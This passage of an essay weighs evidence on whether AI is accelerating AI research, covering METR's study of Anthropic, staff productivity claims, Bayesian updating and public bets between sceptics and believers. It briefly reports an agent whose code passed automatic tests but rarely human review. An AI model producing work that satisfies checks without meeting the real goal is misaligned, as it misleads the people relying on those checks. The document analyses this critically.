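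This is probably the sceptics' best quantitative support, but two of the paper's authors warned in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and only a first draft. They know least about the most important link, which is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better training methods. They say an acceleration could stall for several reasons, such as shortages of data or computing power, or AI whose skills do not extend beyond research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

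A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress for a while. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. For example, if the next improvement takes 20% more work but 40% more work gets done each month, it will take about 14% less time. An acceleration therefore shows that research effort has grown faster than the difficulty of making improvements, and the extra effort may have come from AI, money or more staff.

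### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its investigation of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by Zvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data.

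METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story in Scripps News.

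Some of this evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October. The documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace did not otherwise change.

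METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This bears on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Because METR's doubling is measured against the past, a person can accept METR's estimates and still doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace. But AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, so a comparison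 with no AI at all would give a figure above 1.7.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

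METR looked for the bottlenecks that sceptics predict, in training methods, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no major obstacle to another year of progress. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic removed the analysis of them from the public version.

The result surprised people who had reasoned much as the sceptics do. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's explanation that a clear acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on computing power. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably to produce one. Most METR staff on the project came to believe that an acceleration had happened anyway, although some disagreement remained.

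Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot check how good the reasons for that change of mind were. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies do give it free access to their models. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it also means that sceptics have not seen the strongest evidence against their view.

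### Other explanations for the doubling

More money could have produced part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and running its agents. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. METR accepts that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and thinks those causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

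Spending is only partly a separate explanation, since customers pay Anthropic more when its models are better. That is also a feedback loop, but it depends on the market and a growing number of customers. It would weaken if investors lost confidence or companies stopped finding new uses for AI, no matter how good the models had become at research.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can copy methods that its rivals have already shown to work. METR notes that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for other reasons too. If its normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5. The advantage of starting behind should end once a company catches up. Anthropic had drawn level with OpenAI on Epoch's index by November 2026, so if this explanation is right, its progress should now slow.

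A new method can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated by comparing how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found an acceleration and attributed it to reasoning models. Reasoning models explain the change from the early 2020s better than they explain the change METR measured, because they were already in use during METR's earlier period.

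The index is another weak point because it consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which can make its results misleading. METR (2025) had an agent attempt a few of the real programming tasks from its first trial with developers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Models have improved a great deal since, but a score based only on the tests would still leave out whatever the reviewers objected to. METR therefore claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks. It also found signs that the index can err in the other direction, sometimes growing more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

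### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, the average was about six times. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

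There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value. People often use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have a model draw 40 charts of an experiment when she would have drawn only two herself. She is producing charts 20 times as fast, but she may learn hardly anything more from them.

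In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, which shows how wrong people's own estimates of AI's effect on their speed can be.

The staff's figure could still be roughly right. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times faster and did nothing for the rest, the bottleneck formula would give a total speedup of 1.8 times, close to the acceleration METR found. That would explain how people can feel that AI has transformed their work while their company only doubles its pace. The company would also be near a limit, since even infinitely fast AI in that half of the work could not more than double the overall pace. The match may be a coincidence, because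 nobody has measured what share of the work AI affects.

The amount of code is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies AI more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

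In a simple model of such an inference, research output depends on coding with a weight of one third and on everything else with a weight of two thirds. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output doubles, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With a weight of one fifth for coding, output grows only about 1.5 times. The assumption about quality matters just as much, because an AI model may write 300 lines to do what a careful programmer would do in 100. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

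### Which sceptical predictions have held up

METR's study counts against the prediction that bottlenecks would keep AI's contribution to research too small to notice. The benchmark interval starts at 1.5. Even METR's wider range, which allows for errors of judgement, starts at 1.3, the top of Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026. A sceptic can still attribute much of the increase to money or catching up, but several such explanations would have to be true together to rule out any contribution from AI.

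The pace of Anthropic's benchmark progress nearly doubled without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that progress can go only as fast as training compute grows. Computing power may still matter, because the company may have used much more of it for experiments and agents, and a shortage for those uses could slow research later.

An earlier sceptical essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, found no sign that language models would follow the path of AlphaGo, which trained at Go until it played far better than any person. The Riemann proof weakens that claim for mathematics. In AI research, however, the models METR studied were still mostly assistants, and the essay's point that improving training data is slow work may hold there for some time.

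The evidence is much less damaging to sceptics who doubted that the feedback loop would run away. METR measured a pace about twice the earlier one, which is compatible with a single step up followed by steady progress. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising as each model helped to build the next. METR saw some evidence that growth rates had increased further in recent months, but it would take several more generations of models to distinguish a lasting trend from a temporary increase. Anthropic itself wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that recursive self-improvement in this sense was "not inevitable".

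Doubt about broader work also remains, because METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends to less well-defined tasks. If the acceleration hardly extends to them, AI could become very good at improving its own benchmark scores while progress in management, law or experimental science continued at the old pace.

But the near-term claim does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Suppose a sceptic expects AGI after 20 more years of progress at the old pace. If AI doubled the pace of all the remaining work and it stayed there, she should expect AGI in 10 years. If AI doubled the pace of only half of that work, she should expect it in 15.

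## What evidence should change a sceptic's mind

A sceptic who shortens her forecast from 20 years to 10 because of METR's study has made a large change based on one finding. Whether that change is justified depends on how confident she was beforehand and on the finding's likelihood ratio.

Suppose she gives the near-term claim a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A result with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, which is about 17%. She should still think the claim is probably false, but she should take it more than three times as seriously as before. If two more results of the same strength follow and all three are independent, the ratios multiply:

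1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19

Her credence is then about 77%. But if all three results have a single cause, the second and third add no evidence, and she should stay at about 17%. Most real cases lie between these two. If the second result has a ratio of only 1.5 once she knows about the first, and the third has 1.2, she ends up at about 27%.

### Shared causes and selected successes

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so one improvement in training may let a new model break ten records in the same week. A sceptic who treated these as ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would multiply her odds by about a million and become practically certain of the near-term claim. She would learn more from a result that better benchmark scores do not guarantee, such as success at the vague requests researchers give their agents.

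Failures can also share a cause. If a model fails at ten jobs because it cannot retain information from one week to the next, a sceptic has found one weakness, and a company that fixes it may remove all ten failures.

Companies also choose which successes to announce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gives its model 20 unsolved problems, and that the model solves each one with probability 0.4 if superhuman AI is near and 0.1 if it is far off. Success on a single problem named in advance has a ratio of 4. But if the company tries all 20 and announces only a success, it will almost certainly have one to announce if superhuman AI is near, and it will have one with this probability if it is far off:

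1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The ratio is then only about 1.1, so a sceptic who started at 5% should end up below 6%. The total number of problems solved matters far more. If the problems were independent, the ratio would be about 500 in favour of the claim if the model had solved eight of the 20, and about 90 against it if the model had solved two.

Sceptics also select their evidence. People have so many conversations with chatbots that some will contain absurd mistakes however good the models become, so a collection of these mistakes shows very little unless the collector says how many answers she looked through.

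A person who would raise her credence after a success must also lower it after a failure. In the example, failure on a problem named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, which lowers her credence from 5% to about 3.4%. The change is small because she expected the model to fail. Someone who says a success would prove her right but a failure would prove nothing has miscalculated.

### Extraordinary claims

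Williams cites the principle that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" as one of his reasons for doubt. In terms of odds, this means that a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very high combined likelihood ratio. A person who starts at 5% needs a combined ratio of 19 to reach even odds.

Under this principle, several modest results can together be enough to change a sceptic's mind. Eight independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 26, which is enough for the person who starts at 5%. A single spectacular event may be weak evidence if it was nearly as probable whether or not the claim is true.

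The same event can also be stronger evidence for one sceptic than for another. A sceptic who thought that language models could never find a new idea should have been amazed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and changed her mind a good deal. One who thought that AI succeeds wherever a computer can check the answer had much less reason to be amazed. A sceptic has to say what she expected to happen if she was right before she can say how much a result should change her mind.

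### Tests that sceptics named in advance

Sceptics have sometimes said publicly what evidence would change their minds. In June 2022, after Elon Musk made a prediction about AGI on Twitter, Wadhwa and Marcus offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). The tasks Gary Marcus proposed in his early bets included answering questions about a novel, turning written proofs into a form a computer can check, and making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

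Marcus's most detailed test is the bet he made with Miles Brundage on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage say that four are within the reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four push even the best people to their limits. They left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

| Task | Conditions in the bet |
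|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film | Follow the plot, "know when to laugh" and invent nothing in the summary |
| Read new mainstream novels | Answer questions reliably, "going beyond the literal text" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, "without obvious hallucinations" |
| Learn a new video game | "Almost any" game, "within a few minutes or hours", and solve original puzzles in it |
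| Write legal briefs | "Cogent, persuasive", with no invented cases |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of code | Reliably "bug-free", from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert |
| Write books | "Pulitzer-caliber" fiction and non-fiction, with "little or no human involvement" |
| Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber", with "little or no human involvement" |
| Make scientific discoveries | "Paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber", with "little or no human involvement" |
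| Turn proofs into a form a computer can check | "Arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide, and they may count a task that no company has bothered to attempt if it would be feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage later clarified the last task. The AI has to correctly convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and every proof must rest on results already in libraries of formal mathematics.

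The bet was still open in December 2026. In the middle of the year Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do, but several relevant results came later. Models learned the simple games in ARC-AGI-3, which is some evidence about the fourth task, though those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. Claude's enormous computer-checked proof suggests that the last task may be within reach, but it doesn't replace a trial on 20 papers. The proof is weaker evidence about the task on scientific discovery, because Levent Alpöge guided the work.

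Brundage would lose the bet even if AI could do seven of the ten tasks and failed only to write prize-winning books, write prize-winning screenplays and make Nobel-level discoveries. A reader of the announcement pointed out that those three tasks demand more than he would expect of AGI. A pass would therefore be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI would pass with probability 0.2 if AGI is near and 0.01 if it is not. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise a sceptic's probability that AGI is near from 5% to about 51%. A failure would lower it only to about 4%, so a win for Marcus would be little evidence that AGI is far away.

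If Brundage loses, he has to give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus has to give only $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he loses. At these odds Brundage would need to be more than 91% confident to expect a gain. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. The site's forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the achievements on an earlier, easier list of Marcus's before 2030.

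Other tests have reached or nearly reached their deadlines. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* describes how the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake in a bet against this to $10 million. Musk's guess was wrong by most definitions.

A sceptical bet is also about to fail. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) agreed to settle at the end of 2026. Remmelt would win $25,000 or lose $5,000, so the bet was worth taking only if the probability of a crash was at least one in six. For Remmelt to win, at least two of three things had to happen: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic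 together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. This counts against people who expected the industry to collapse, but it is weak evidence about AGI, because a company can sell a lot of software that never matches human intelligence.

The views of other sceptics suggest tests, even where they did not offer them as bets:

- Arvind Narayanan would be wrong if the products of self-improving AI transformed hospitals, courts and factories within two or three years.
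- A robot that learned an unfamiliar household job after a few hours of practice would count heavily against Yann LeCun's view that today's approach is a dead end, if a language model were doing the learning.
- For François Chollet, the result to watch for is a model that does well on a new kind of task the first time anyone tests it, before any company has trained for it.

### Moved goalposts

AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears*, written before GPT-5 came out, wishes Marcus would commit to "a line in the sand" beyond which he would admit he was wrong, and predicts he will keep moving the goalposts. This overlooks the tasks he had proposed for a bet as early as 2022. But the complaint raises a real difficulty, because people on both sides do replace tests when they dislike the results, sometimes rightly.

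Two checks help distinguish a fair correction to a test from moving the goalposts. The first is whether anyone has shown that the old test measured something other than what people had thought. The second is whether the person proposing the new test has said what result would count against her, and by when.

Chollet's switch from coloured grids to games does well on both questions. A model that had nearly mastered the grids did badly on the games, so the grids had not measured a general ability to handle new puzzles. The games could then provide evidence against his view, and within six months a model running with its provider's own software had nearly mastered them. OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified also does well on the first question, since its auditors found particular tests that rejected correct programs.

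In *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (Antithesis, 2026), Marcus repeats his claim that AGI requires symbolic methods. This claim is harder to judge. If any model that calls an ordinary program counts as symbolic AI, no commercial system's success could be evidence against it. To make the claim testable, Marcus would have to say how much of a task explicit rules must handle.

Believers should have to answer the same questions. An executive who predicts AGI by a certain year, and then calls the term unhelpful when the year arrives, has avoided having the prediction tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more useful response to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. The post proposes a version of the forecast precise enough to turn out true or false and gives it about a 6% chance, but still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction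 at all. If powerful AI in this sense has not arrived by spring 2027, that will count against Anthropic's judgement, but only slightly against people who expect AGI a few years later.

A sceptic who learns that a benchmark was flawed should still give the result some weight, unless the flaw explains all of it. Suppose she thought success on the benchmark would have a likelihood ratio of 4, and then learned that models had seen some of the questions in training. She may reasonably lower the ratio to 1.5.

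### Who changed their mind in 2025

During 2025 many forecasters moved their predicted dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* puts the chance of full automation of AI research at about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. The first figure is low mostly because of how fast AI would have to improve. For AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, its time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) would have to double every 96 days on average, twice as fast as the long-term trend. The post gives this a chance of about 25%, though its author thought it much more likely at the start of the year.

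The AI Futures Project also pushed back its forecasts. In an update at the end of December, its model put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his own estimate was "around 2030". In Antena 3's Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the risk expert Malcolm Murray says many other people pushed back their dates that year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

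Andrej Karpathy moved the other way in the same months. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had good first-hand evidence and was correcting a view he had stated in public, but in the second remark he was writing about programming and did not mention a date for AGI. An 80,000 Hours episode quotes both remarks. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, had just finished researching a piece on why people expected AGI later, and he calls that piece perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

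### Who changed their mind in 2026

In 2026 the same kind of evidence led forecasters to predict earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is about software tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long. That fivefold difference is about 2.3 doublings, or nine months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The author therefore expected faster progress in 2026 than before. But the finding also gives some support to sceptics who think AI's success depends on checkable answers, because it widens the gap between easily checked tasks and the rest.

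In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts and those of experts, superforecasters and company leaders. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

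Todd names two mistakes he made. He assumed that the pace would fall halfway back to the slower trend from before 2024, and it did not. He also read a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points, when on a steady exponential trend it is a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Problem until about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If a hypothetical believer had given it 50%, the solution OpenAI announced in September 2026 would, once mathematicians accepted it, favour her view of AI in mathematics over Todd's by about seven to one. Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

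These misses all come from benchmarks and mathematics, so they count as a few pieces of evidence rather than a dozen. Todd also reports results that fit the slower view. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none. His forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may prove too high. The company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done fairly well by allowing six to 18 months for what they predicted within six.

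METR's study of Anthropic changed people's views the most. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&amp;D Acceleration* (2025) said that AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. By November 2026, METR thought that AI had already helped to double Anthropic's pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He argues that anyone who changed their views greatly because of the report must have made a mistake before, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. This is too strong as a general rule, because people can reasonably be surprised, but it is fair about the part of the finding that was already public. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

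Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted parts. She reasons that a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. Since computing power did not grow faster, she thinks the methods must have improved two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of those improvements rises with the square root of labour:

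increase in labour needed = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast. She finds this surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. But the staff's answer fits the bottleneck formula about as well if AI speeds up only half of the work, so it is weak evidence for either view.

Several prominent people brought their forecasts forward within two weeks. Kokotajlo returned to 2027, less than a year after moving away from it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed that models do not learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. On 19 November the website Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline adds that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the next year. An admission of error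 is most useful as evidence when the reader knows who made it, what that person had predicted, and which fact changed the prediction.

These changes of mind are not independent either. Most of the people involved read the same report, relied on METR's judgement about the same redacted evidence, and talked to one another. A sceptic who has already taken the report into account should not shift her view much further for each person it persuaded. She should give more weight to someone who was persuaded by different evidence, as Karpathy was when he used the new agents himself.

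Some people did not change their minds. Mother Jones reports that a sceptic of the intelligence explosion wrote that the study "is missing too much". Cotra herself agreed that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. Missing evidence is a good reason for a smaller change, but not for none. Suppose that METR would report an acceleration with probability 0.8 if AI were really speeding up research greatly, and 0.2 if it were not. The ratio is 4. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the redacted evidence is worthless, in which case METR would be equally likely to report an acceleration either way, should use a ratio of:

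(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4

A sceptic who previously gave a great acceleration a 5% chance should now give it about 11%, compared with 17% if she trusted METR completely.

### Observations to look for

An observation is useful if a sceptic and a believer would assign it very different probabilities. The table lists possible examples for each form of doubt. Several require tests that do not exist yet, but a company or an independent group could create and run them.

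| Form of doubt | Would weaken it | Would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of AGI have always failed | AI completes month-long software projects half the time by the end of 2027, as the faster trends predict | AI still cannot do this by the end of 2028, later than even the slow trend predicts |
| The predictions are hype | Independent researchers see Anthropic's full data, publish them and confirm the doubling | The full data show that money or catching up explains most of the doubling |
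| Language models lack something essential | After six months in one job, a model has improved as much as a person would | Models fail each new kind of task until companies train them for it |
| Intelligence is not one scale | The weakest abilities, such as planning and judgement, improve as fast as mathematics | Mathematics keeps advancing while those abilities hardly improve |
| Test scores do not carry over to real work | On a fixed sample of real requests, the 80% time horizon doubles every four or five months | That horizon takes a year or more to double while benchmark scores keep rising |
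| AI will not speed up its own development for long | The pace rises again with each of several new models, without faster growth in spending | Anthropic's pace falls back towards its old rate while its staff use AI as much as ever |
| Society will change slowly | Large firms, hospitals and courts reorganise around AI within two or three years | Reliable agents are on sale for years but most organisations work much as before |
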